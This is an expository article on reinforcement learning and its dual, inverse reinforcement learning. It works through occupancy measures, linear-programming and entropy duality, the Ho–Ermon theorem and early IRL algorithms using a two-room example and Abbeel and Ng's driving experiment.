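# Reinforcement Learning with a Fixed Reward and Its Dual, Inverse Reinforcement Learning

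## What is given and what is learned in each problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The reward function assigns a number to each action available in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes behaviour as its input, such as recordings of people driving, and produces a reward function that would explain it. Reinforcement learning suits problems where somebody can write down what counts as success, such as the score of a game. IRL is useful when nobody can, or when the reward itself is what someone wants to learn about, as when a biologist studies foraging bees to find out what trade-offs they make.

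Lecturers at McGill University (2024) pose the inverse problem as whether we can recover the reward, given the optimal behaviour and the dynamics of the world. The two problems share nearly all the vocabulary needed to make this question precise.

### The shared model

A Markov decision process models someone making a sequence of choices in a world that responds partly by chance. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a distribution D over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function r(s,a). The process is called "Markov" because the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action. IRL starts from such a process without its reward function, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) write as MDP\R in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement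 Learning*.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Anyone who follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite, and comparing two endless streams of reward would require another method.

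Since the world and the policy may both involve chance, the return varies from one trajectory to the next. The value function is its average, for a person who starts in state s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ G | s₀ = s, π ]

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. Write V(s) for that highest value and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a once and behaving optimally afterwards. The two quantities determine each other:

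Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

The last definition looks like bookkeeping, but much of the theory rests on it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ^π(s,a) = Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a | π), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Its entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ). With it, the average value of a policy over starting states becomes a plain weighted sum:

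value of π = Σ ρ^π(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all states and actions

This formula depends on behaviour and environment only through ρ, and on preferences only through r. Reinforcement learning fixes r and varies ρ, and IRL does the reverse. The formal duality between them starts from this reversal.

### The two problems side by side

| | Forward problem (reinforcement learning) | Inverse problem (IRL) |
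|---|---|---|
| Given | States, actions, discount factor and reward function; either the transition probabilities or a chance to act and see what happens | States, actions, discount factor and, in the classical version, the transition probabilities; the demonstrator's policy or a sample of trajectories |
| Sought | A policy with the highest value | A reward function that explains the behaviour |
| Assumed | The reward function expresses what the designer wants | The demonstrator's behaviour comes from some reward function by a rule the learner knows; in the simplest case, by perfect optimisation |

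*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes IRL as reinforcement learning with input and output exchanged. This description is fair but incomplete, because the table has two asymmetries. One is whether the learner needs the transition probabilities. Many reinforcement learning methods don't need them, because the learner can try an action and record the reward and the next state. In the classical version of IRL, the learner cannot experiment on the demonstrator's behalf, and Arora and Doshi list full knowledge of the transitions among its inputs.

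The bottom row of the table matters more. In the forward problem, reward and policy are linked by definition, because the optimal policy is the one that maximises value. In the inverse problem, that link is a factual claim about a person or an animal, and it may be false. Abbeel and Ng make a weaker claim, that their demonstrator tries to optimise a reward function "without necessarily succeeding". The learner usually also has to assume a form for the reward. Common choices, according to Arora and Doshi, are a weighted sum of known features, a probability distribution over reward functions, and a neural network.

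### A world with two rooms

In a simple example, a person is in one of two rooms, A or B. A person in A can stay there (reward 0), take the door to B (reward 0) or take the stairs to B, which is tiring (reward −1). In B, the only action is to stay, which gives a reward of 1 at every step. Each action always has the same result, and the discount factor is 0.9.

To solve the forward problem, start with B, whose value depends on nothing else. A step there pays 1 and leads back to B, so V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × V(B), which gives V(B) = 10. Now compare the three actions in A:

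| Action in A | Reward now | Next room and its value | Q(A, action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0 | B, 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Stay one step | 0 | A, 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Stairs | −1 | B, 10 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |

The row for staying depends on V(A) itself, but this circularity is harmless here. Staying yields 0.9 times V(A), which is less than V(A) because V(A) is positive. Staying therefore can't be the largest entry, so V(A) comes from the door and equals 9. The optimal policy takes the door at once. Staying one step before taking the door lowers the value by 0.9, purely through delay, and taking the stairs lowers it by 1.

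The occupancy measure gives the same answer. A person who starts in A and takes the door does so once, at time 0, so the door has a count of 1. The steps in B then contribute 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding gives 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9. For the stairs, the counts are again 1 and 9, and the sum is −1 + 9 = 8. A person who never leaves A has a count of 10 for staying and a value of 0.

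Suppose now that an observer knows the layout of the rooms and the discount factor but none of the rewards, and sees the person take the door. If the person is optimising, the observer can conclude that the door is at least as good as the stairs and that leaving now is at least as good as waiting, but not by how much. Many reward functions fit this behaviour, whereas the forward problem had only one answer. The person would take the door if the reward in B were 100 per step, and also if it were 0 and each step spent lingering in A had a reward of −1, in which case they would be leaving only to escape A.

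### Where the inverse problem came from

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. By the early 1960s they had a well-developed theory of how to compute the best controller for a machine given a performance index, their term for the quantity to optimise. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) reversed the problem by taking a control law as given and looking for every performance index for which it is optimal. He solved the case of a linear system whose properties do not change over time, with a linear control law, a single control variable and a quadratic loss. He showed that a stable control law is optimal for some loss of this kind exactly when its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. The return difference, a concept from classical feedback engineering, compares a signal fed into the control loop with the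 signal that comes back around. A stable controller can fail this test, in which case no loss function in Kalman's class makes it optimal.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) credits Kalman with the idea of inverse optimal control and places IRL after it. Arora and Doshi separate the two fields by output, which is a map from states to actions in inverse optimal control and a reward in IRL. That distinction may hold for some later work, but not for Kalman's own statement, where the control law is the input.

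Economists came to the problem differently. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, and replacing it too late risks a breakdown with passengers on board. Rust had maintenance records for 162 buses over about ten years and estimated his model on 104 of them. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, and the action was keep or replace. Rust knew what a new engine cost, roughly $8,000 on average for those buses. He had no figures for ordinary running costs or breakdowns, and nobody records the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. He therefore used the mileages at which Zurcher replaced engines to infer how costly Zurcher considered a high-mileage engine. That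 cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed.

In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" problem and contrasts it with a large literature in operations research that starts from an objective and derives the best replacement rule. Classical IRL takes the dynamics as known, but Rust estimated the process by which engines accumulate wear along with the objective. He also departed from later work in machine learning by treating Zurcher's optimality as a null hypothesis and testing it against the data. Economists call this kind of work structural estimation, and they call models like Rust's dynamic discrete choice models. Researchers are still joining this literature with the one on IRL, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two together as ways of inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour.

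Inverse reinforcement learning reached machine learning through Russell's three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), which gives several reasons for studying the problem. Humans and animals do not display their reward functions, so a scientist who wants to model them as reward maximisers has to infer the reward. A machine that learns a task by watching someone skilled may do better to recover the demonstrator's reward first and then use it to work out its own behaviour. People also constantly balance speed against cost or risk, and an observer may know which factors matter to them but not the weights. Arora and Doshi attribute a further point to Russell, that a reward function transfers to a changed environment better than a policy does.

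*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what an observer normally has.

### Reward as a description of the task

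Abbeel and Ng justify learning the reward, rather than copying the behaviour directly, by citing what they call a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes a similar, earlier argument from Ng and Russell, that the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

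A reward can take far fewer numbers to describe than a policy. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test environments, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the learner chooses one of four directions in each cell, so a policy written as a table needs 16,384 entries. The reward depends only on which of 64 large blocks a cell belongs to, so 64 weights describe it completely, and the experimenters set about nine in ten of those weights to zero. The description can also be short in a real application. Arora and Doshi report that an early project on helicopter flight captured an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features. These descriptions are short partly because somebody had already chosen suitable features for the grid and for flying. With badly chosen features, the same preferences might take thousands of numbers to describe, or be impossible to write down.

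Abbeel and Ng use driving to argue that people should learn rewards from demonstrations. A driver weighs following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians, a mild liking for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng can drive, but they doubt that they could state the weights. An algorithm can use a reward only if it is expressed as a function of the states of the road, so calling the true reward the driver's "personal happiness" is not enough. They report that in practice engineers adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right. These engineers are already solving a small inverse problem by hand, since they start from the behaviour they want and look for numbers that produce it.

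Transferability is easiest to see in the two rooms. If someone locks the door, a machine that copied the policy "take the door" has no usable instruction. A machine that has the reward function can solve the forward problem again. Taking the stairs is worth 8 and staying in A forever is worth 0, so it takes the stairs. Arora and Doshi make the same argument for subtler changes, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, which can ruin a learned policy while the reward function remains valid. The argument assumes that the machine has the right penalty for the stairs. Someone who has only watched a person use the door can't tell whether that penalty is 1 or 20, and at 20 the right choice is to stay in A.

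Another question is whether a reward function can describe every task. The reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the assumptions the field should re-examine. Google DeepMind (2021) poses a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must turn it into a learning signal for an agent, Bob. The underlying paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), considers three types of task Alice might want to convey: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, or a partial ranking of trajectories. Reward functions can express many tasks of each type, but the paper proves that each type also includes tasks that no reward function on states and actions can capture.

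A reward can fail to express a task when the state omits a relevant detail. For example, Alice wants Bob to walk down a corridor on either the left or the right without switching sides, but the state records only how far along he is. If "always left" and "always right" are both to be optimal, then left and right must be equally good at every point, so zigzagging is optimal too. If the state also records which side Bob was on a moment ago, the reward can penalise switching. Omitting the previous side can also mislead inverse reinforcement learning. If a person walks the whole corridor on the left and the states record only distance, an observer can fit the behaviour with a reward for being on the left, even though the person has no such preference and merely dislikes changing sides.

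## In what sense is reward learning the dual of behaviour learning?

People informally call inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the dual of reinforcement learning because it swaps the input and output, inferring a reward from behaviour instead of learning behaviour from a reward. In the exact sense used in optimisation theory, the dual of reinforcement learning is a problem whose solution gives the values of states, not a reward function. IRL is the dual of a different problem, which is to find a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

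In optimisation, a dual problem comes from replacing constraints with prices. Suppose a firm maximises profit and may use at most 100 hours of machine time. Now suppose the limit is replaced by a price, which the firm pays for every hour above 100 and receives for every hour below. The firm can do at least as well as before, since it can still keep to the limit. Its maximum profit at any price is therefore an upper bound on the original maximum, and the dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound. If that bound equals the original maximum, strong duality holds, and the price equals the value of one more hour of machine time. The price is the dual variable, also called a Lagrange multiplier.

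### The forward problem as a linear program

The value of a policy is the sum of ρ(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the occupancy measure ρ. The forward problem would be easy if ρ could be any table of numbers, but an agent can't spend time in a room without getting there first. Each state s therefore has a flow constraint:

Σ ρ(s,a) over actions a = D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′), summed over all s′ and a′

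The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side adds up the two ways a visit can happen, which are starting in s and arriving there from the previous step. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) cites two standard results about these constraints. The first is that the constraints, together with ρ ≥ 0, describe exactly the occupancy measures that policies can produce. The second is that each such measure belongs to only one policy, which is found by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s. That division fails in a state with no visits, where *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives every action equal probability.

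The forward problem is now a linear program, meaning that both the objective and the constraints are linear:

maximise Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), subject to ρ ≥ 0 and the flow constraint of every state

In the two-room world, the person starts in A with a discount factor of 0.9, and the two constraints are

stay + door + stairs = 1 + 0.9 × stay

B = 0.9 × (door + stairs + B)

where each word stands for the occupancy of that action and B for the occupancy of the single action in room B. The second equation gives B = 9 × (door + stairs). The objective, B − stairs, therefore equals 9 × door + 8 × stairs. The first equation gives 0.1 × stay + door + stairs = 1, so the best choice is door = 1 and everything else in A = 0. The maximum is 9, as before.

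### State values as prices

To find the dual, attach a price V(s) to the flow constraint of each state and add the priced constraints to the objective:

Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) + Σ V(s) [ D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) − Σ ρ(s,a) ]

Collecting everything that multiplies the same ρ(s,a) turns this into

Σ D(s) V(s) + Σ ρ(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ]

With the flow constraints gone, ρ only has to be non-negative. If the square bracket is positive for some state and action, raising that ρ(s,a) makes the total as large as one likes, and the prices give no useful bound. If no bracket is positive, the best choice makes the second sum zero and leaves Σ D(s) V(s). The dual problem is therefore

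minimise Σ D(s) V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) for every s and a

The optimal value function solves this program. In the two rooms, the constraint for B is V(B) ≥ 1 + 0.9 × V(B), so V(B) is at least 10. V(A) must then be at least 9 for the door, at least 8 for the stairs, and at least 0.9 × V(A) for staying. The smallest V(A) is therefore 9, which equals the maximum of the original program. The door's constraint holds with equality, and the slack is 1 for the stairs and 0.9 for staying, the same as their losses in the forward problem.

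V(B) = 10 is a shadow price, since one extra start in room B would add 10 to the objective. It isn't a reward, because the rewards are fixed inputs to both programs. This world also has only two state values but four rewards, one for each action in each room.

Which of the two programs is called the original is a matter of convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from the program over values, so its dual variable is the occupancy measure. *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (Pasula, 2020) describes the corresponding pair for average reward per step, with the value function as the dual variable. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "dual RL" for an unconstrained form of the forward problem's dual, and shows that several methods for learning behaviour from recorded data are instances of it.

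### Adding entropy

A linear objective is a poor starting point for the inverse problem. Every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. People also vary their choices, and a linear objective cannot single out a policy that mixes actions because, as Zahavy and colleagues point out, every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

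Adding a bonus for randomness removes both difficulties. The causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E[ Σ γ^t × (−ln π(a_t | s_t)) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The quantity −ln π(a | s) is large when an action is improbable, so its average, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the actions are. A deterministic policy has entropy 0, and one that tosses a fair coin between two actions has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at every step. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* that "causal" means each action may depend on the states so far but not on later ones. They justify maximising entropy in the usual way, by arguing that the most random policy that fits the observations adds the fewest unsupported assumptions.

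Entropy can also be written in terms of occupancies:

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) ln [ ρ(s,a) / Σ ρ(s,a′) ], with the inner sum over actions a′

Ho and Ermon prove that this function is strictly concave, meaning that the entropy of the average of two different occupancy measures is higher than the average of their entropies. A strictly concave function has at most one maximum on a convex set, and adding a linear term such as Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) keeps it strictly concave. The forward problem with entropy therefore has exactly one solution for each reward function, whereas the linear program could have many.

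The solution is the soft-optimal policy, and it has a simple form. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives it from the choice in a single state:

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over actions a

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q is defined as before, but in the definition of V, the logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum. It exceeds that maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. In room A, the soft-optimal policy takes the door with probability 46%, stays with probability 38% and takes the stairs with probability 17% (rounded). The door is e ≈ 2.718 times as probable as the stairs because its Q is higher by 1.

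Kang proves that the choice probabilities produced by the entropy bonus can also arise in the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use, so using the bonus doesn't require assuming that people enjoy being unpredictable. In these models, each action's reward also includes a private random shock that the person sees but the observer does not, and the person always picks the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the two models predict the same behaviour, and an observer can't distinguish them using any record of states and actions.

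### Pricing the match with the demonstrator

Write ρ_E for the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon's result concerns the following problem, in which ρ ranges over the occupancy measures that policies can produce:

maximise H(ρ), subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every s and a

As a search for behaviour this is trivial, since only ρ_E satisfies the constraints. The prices are what make it useful. Attach a price r(s,a) to each matching constraint:

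L(ρ,r) = H(ρ) + Σ r(s,a) [ ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ]

Now hold the prices fixed and maximise over ρ. The terms with ρ_E don't depend on ρ, so what remains is to maximise H(ρ) + Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a). This is the forward problem with entropy, and the prices play the part of the reward function. Call the result g(r):

g(r) = max over ρ of [ H(ρ) + Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) ] − Σ ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a)

The dual problem is to choose r to minimise g(r). Ho and Ermon, who use costs instead of rewards, identify this as maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues had introduced some years earlier.

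Subtracting the demonstrator's entropy H(ρ_E) from g(r) gives the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy could achieve under r, minus the total that the demonstrator's policy achieves. This difference can't be negative, because the demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates. The goal of IRL is to find a reward function that reduces it to zero.

IRL is therefore the dual of occupancy matching. Reinforcement learning is the inner maximisation in that dual, which is why classical IRL algorithms, a form of dual ascent, repeatedly solve a forward reinforcement learning problem.

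| | Forward linear program | Occupancy matching |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises | Reward | Causal entropy |
| Priced constraints | Flow into and out of each state | Agreement with the demonstrator on each action in each state |
| Dual variables | State values V(s) | Rewards r(s,a) |
| Reward function | Given | Found as the prices |

Ho and Ermon leave the flow constraints unpriced, but pricing them as well brings both kinds of dual variable into one equation. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ(s,a) to zero gives

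ln π(a | s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

An observer can estimate the left side from behaviour. The right side mixes rewards with state values, and behaviour alone doesn't separate them.

### An example with two actions

The smallest case has one state, two actions and a single decision, so γ = 0 and occupancies are just probabilities. The demonstrator chooses the first action 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The matching problem has only one candidate, with an entropy of

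−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.179 + 0.322 = 0.500

For the dual, set the reward of the second action to 0 and call the reward of the first d. Only the difference matters here, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither the policy nor g. The formula for soft values gives

g(d) = ln(e^d + 1) − 0.8 × d

| Reward difference d | Probability of the first action under the soft-optimal policy | g(d) |
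|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.513 |
| ln 4 = 1.386 | 80.0% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.527 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.649 |

The slope of g is the soft-optimal probability of the first action minus 0.8, so g is lowest where that probability, e^d/(e^d + 1), equals 0.8, which gives d = ln 4. The lowest value is ln 5 − 0.8 × ln 4 = 0.500, the same as the entropy in the matching problem. If the person faced this choice forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum and the entropy would both be ten times as large, and the reward difference would still be ln 4.

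In the two-room world, the observer saw a person take the door but couldn't tell how unpleasant the stairs were. Here the observer can calculate how much worse one action is than the other, because the demonstrator sometimes takes the worse action and the model relates how often that happens to the difference between the two. The result depends on the weight the model gives to entropy. With a weight of 2, the same 80% and 20% imply a difference of 2 × ln 4.

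### Why the policy comes back

For two actions the priced problem is simple enough to inspect directly. With p as the probability of the first action,

L(p,d) = H(p) + d × (p − 0.8)

We can treat this as a game in which one side picks p to make L large and the other picks d to make it small. If p is chosen first and differs from 0.8, the other side can push L down without limit by making d very large or very negative. The best first choice is therefore p = 0.8, which gives L = 0.500 whatever d is. If d is chosen first, the best choice is ln 4, and the best reply is again p = 0.8. L is the same in either order, which is called strong duality. Neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so p = 0.8 and d = ln 4 form a saddle point. IRL finds the reward half of the saddle point, and reinforcement learning on that reward finds the policy half.

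The general argument has the same structure. The set of occupancy measures is convex, since it consists of all non-negative solutions to linear equations, and the entropy is concave, so strong duality holds. The demonstrator's occupancy measure ρ_E therefore maximises L(ρ,r) if r is an optimal price function. Strict concavity makes this maximiser unique, so solving the forward problem for r returns ρ_E. Dividing ρ_E by its state totals then gives the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator visits. Without the entropy term this last step would fail, because two actions with equal rewards would make every p optimal, and unequal rewards would put all the probability on one action.

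Only the policy is unique, since adding a constant to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. An optimal reward must also exist, which Ho and Ermon's proof assumes. If a demonstrator always takes the first action, g(d) = ln(e^d + 1) − d, which falls towards 0 as d grows but never reaches it, so no optimal reward exists. The same is true for the person in room A who always takes the door, because any finite penalty leaves some probability of taking the stairs.

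### Penalising the reward

Exact matching is too strict for real data, so Ho and Ermon add a convex function ψ(r) that penalises some reward functions more than others. IRL then minimises ψ(r) + g(r). The earlier reasoning about the order of moves still holds, so one can fix the policy first and let the reward respond. The best response involves the convex conjugate of ψ, defined as

ψ*(x) = max over r of [ Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) − ψ(r) ]

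Substituting x = ρ_E − ρ_π gives the general theorem. Running reinforcement learning on the output of IRL produces the policy that maximises

H(π) − ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π)

A penalty on rewards thus determines how much mismatch in behaviour is tolerated. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the choice of ψ* central, and many imitation methods differ mainly in this choice.

| Penalty ψ on reward functions | Resulting measure of mismatch ψ* |
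|---|---|
| The same for all | Infinite unless the occupancies agree exactly |
| None for weighted sums of given features with a weight vector of length at most 1; infinite for the rest | Straight-line distance between the two policies' feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method |
| None for weighted averages of given basis rewards; infinite for the rest | The learner's largest shortfall on any single basis reward |
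| α/2 times the sum of squared rewards | Sum of squared differences in occupancy, divided by 2α |
| Ho and Ermon's own, which adapts to the demonstrations | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant; the basis of generative adversarial imitation learning |

With the squared penalty at α = 0.1, IRL on the 80/20 demonstrator returns rewards of about 0.54 and −0.54, a difference of 1.08 instead of the 1.386 found without the penalty. The resulting policy takes the first action 74.6% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 80%. Maximising entropy minus the squared mismatch directly gives the same 74.6%, as the theorem predicts. Because the penalty pulls the rewards together, someone who read them as an estimate of the person's preferences would conclude that those preferences were weaker than the behaviour implied.

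Restricting the reward functions can do more damage. If every permitted reward treats the two actions alike, the learned policy picks each half the time, however often the demonstrator chose the first. Ho and Ermon give this as the reason methods with a few fixed features often fail to imitate. Such methods have to encode the demonstrator's behaviour as a permitted reward, which is sometimes impossible.

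### Convex Markov decision processes

Zahavy and colleagues extend the same idea beyond imitation. In a convex Markov decision process, the task is to minimize a convex function f of the occupancy measure ρ, which replaces the reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses f(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a). If f measures the distance to ρ_E, the task is imitation, and if f is the negative entropy, the task is to explore as evenly as possible.

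A convex function is the upper envelope of the straight lines that lie below it. Fenchel duality turns this into a formula, under a mild continuity condition:

f(ρ) = max over λ of [ Σ λ(s,a) ρ(s,a) − f*(λ) ]

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, and the λ(s,a) are the slopes. For fixed λ, minimising over ρ is an ordinary forward problem with reward −λ, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as a subroutine.

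In Ho and Ermon's theorem, one can find the best λ, set the reward to −λ and solve a single forward problem. Zahavy and colleagues prove that this fails in general, because for some convex objectives f, no fixed reward function has the same solutions as f. The 80/20 demonstrator is an example if f is half the squared distance to (0.8, 0.2). At the solution, the distance and all the slopes are zero, so the reward is zero and every policy is optimal for it. Ho and Ermon avoid this by keeping the entropy in the inner problem, where its curvature makes the optimal policy unique. Fenchel duality instead moves all the curvature into f* and leaves the inner problem linear.

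As a remedy, Zahavy and colleagues propose changing the reward from round to round and averaging the resulting behaviour. In the simplest version, the reward in each round depends on the average so far. For the 80/20 demonstrator, it favours the first action when that action's share is below 80% and the second when it is above. Each round's policy chooses only one action, but the running average approaches 80/20. For suitable algorithms, the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Because the reward keeps changing, no single reward function describes what the learner was maximising.

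### What the theorem assumes

Ho and Ermon prove their theorem for finitely many states and actions. They also assume that the transition probabilities are known, since these define the set of occupancy measures, and that ρ_E is known exactly. In practice, an observer has only a finite set of recordings. In Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells with four actions each, exact matching imposes 65,536 constraints, and a modest sample would leave most of the observed counts at zero. The learner would then have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon call exact matching impractical for this reason and use the penalised form in their experiments.

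The strongest version of the result, exact recovery of the policy, also allows every reward function on states and actions. This limits what one can conclude from the theorem, because it guarantees a reward that reproduces the behaviour whether or not the demonstrator was pursuing anything. Setting r(s,a) = ln π(a | s) always works, provided that the demonstrator gives every action some probability. Each state then has a soft value of ln 1 = 0, and the soft-optimal policy is the demonstrator's own. Suppose the 80/20 demonstrator has no preference and rolls a ten-sided die, taking the first action on any number up to eight. IRL still returns a reward difference of ln 4.

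Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, object that occupancy matching may not lead to a correct reward even when the demonstrator has one. They are concerned with methods that estimate Q and then use the Bellman equation, which links Q to the reward, to work backwards to the reward. They show that the learner's shortfall in reward equals the average error in this equation over the demonstrator's occupancies. Matching therefore forces the average error to zero, but individual errors can still cancel. If two actions occur equally often and the equation is off by +1 for one and −1 for the other, the average error is zero but both recovered rewards are wrong by 1.

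This does not contradict Ho and Ermon. In their exact setting, the reward is a dual variable and Q is computed from it, so Q satisfies the Bellman equation by construction. The objection applies when someone fits Q to data by matching averages. How much it matters depends on the purpose. Kang and colleagues note that occupancy matching has improved routes in Google Maps, where good routes are the goal. They want to use rewards for tasks such as predicting how customers would respond to a coupon they have never received, which requires the reward to be right for each action separately.

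## How do algorithms recover a reward from behaviour, and at what cost?

The duality theorem identifies IRL's target reward function but gives no method for finding it. Methods differ mainly in how they use the forward problem. Early ones turn it into a set of constraints or solve it in full for every candidate reward, while later ones solve it only partly or avoid it.

### Optimality as a set of inequalities

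Ng and Russell's linear program never solves a forward problem. It applies when the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy. Under a known policy, the value of each action is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so "the demonstrated action is at least as good as this alternative" is a linear inequality. In the two-room world, where the person takes the door, there are two such inequalities:

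r(door) − r(stairs) ≥ 0

0.1 × r(door) + 0.9 × r(B) − r(stay) ≥ 0

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies both, so the program needs a rule for choosing among solutions. It maximises the sum over states of the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the best alternative, minus λ times the total size of the rewards, while keeping each reward within a fixed range.

With a range of −1 to 1 and no penalty, the program returns 1 for the door, 1 for B, and −1 for both staying and the stairs. The true rewards were 0 for the door, 1 for B, 0 for staying and −1 for the stairs. With a penalty of λ = 0.51, the program returns 1 for the door, −0.9 for staying and 0 for everything else. This answer explains the behaviour just as well, but it gives no reward for being in B, even though that reward was the person's actual reason for going there.

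### Solving the forward problem for every guess

Abbeel and Ng need only recordings of the demonstrator, not the whole policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and compute each policy's feature totals, meaning the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the totals of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length at most 1. A learner can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator without knowing the weights. The algorithm has three steps:

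1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε. Otherwise solve the forward problem with these weights, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

The limit on length makes step 2 a quadratic program, the same one a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points. When the algorithm stops, a person can choose a policy from the list, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the demonstrator's.

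This method can match a demonstrator's behaviour while learning little about the reward. Suppose the demonstrator takes the first of two actions 80% of the time, each action is a feature, and the starting policy always takes the second action. Step 2 then gives the first action a reward 1.41 higher than the second, and the forward problem returns the policy that always takes the first action. Using this new policy 80% of the time and the starting policy 20% of the time matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. The 1.41 difference comes entirely from the limit on the length of the weights and would be the same if the demonstrator took the first action 60% of the time. Abbeel and Ng stress that their guarantee covers performance, not recovery of the reward.

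They tested the method in a driving simulator in which the learner's car was faster than all the others. For each of five driving styles, one of the researchers drove for two minutes. The algorithm then ran for 30 rounds, and a person inspected the resulting policies and picked one.

| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
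| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerving off the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collisions, but the learned weight on collisions is more than ten times as large for the one who was aiming at other cars. Other weights are less informative. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for these lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The experiment had no true reward, so the learned policies could not be scored against one.

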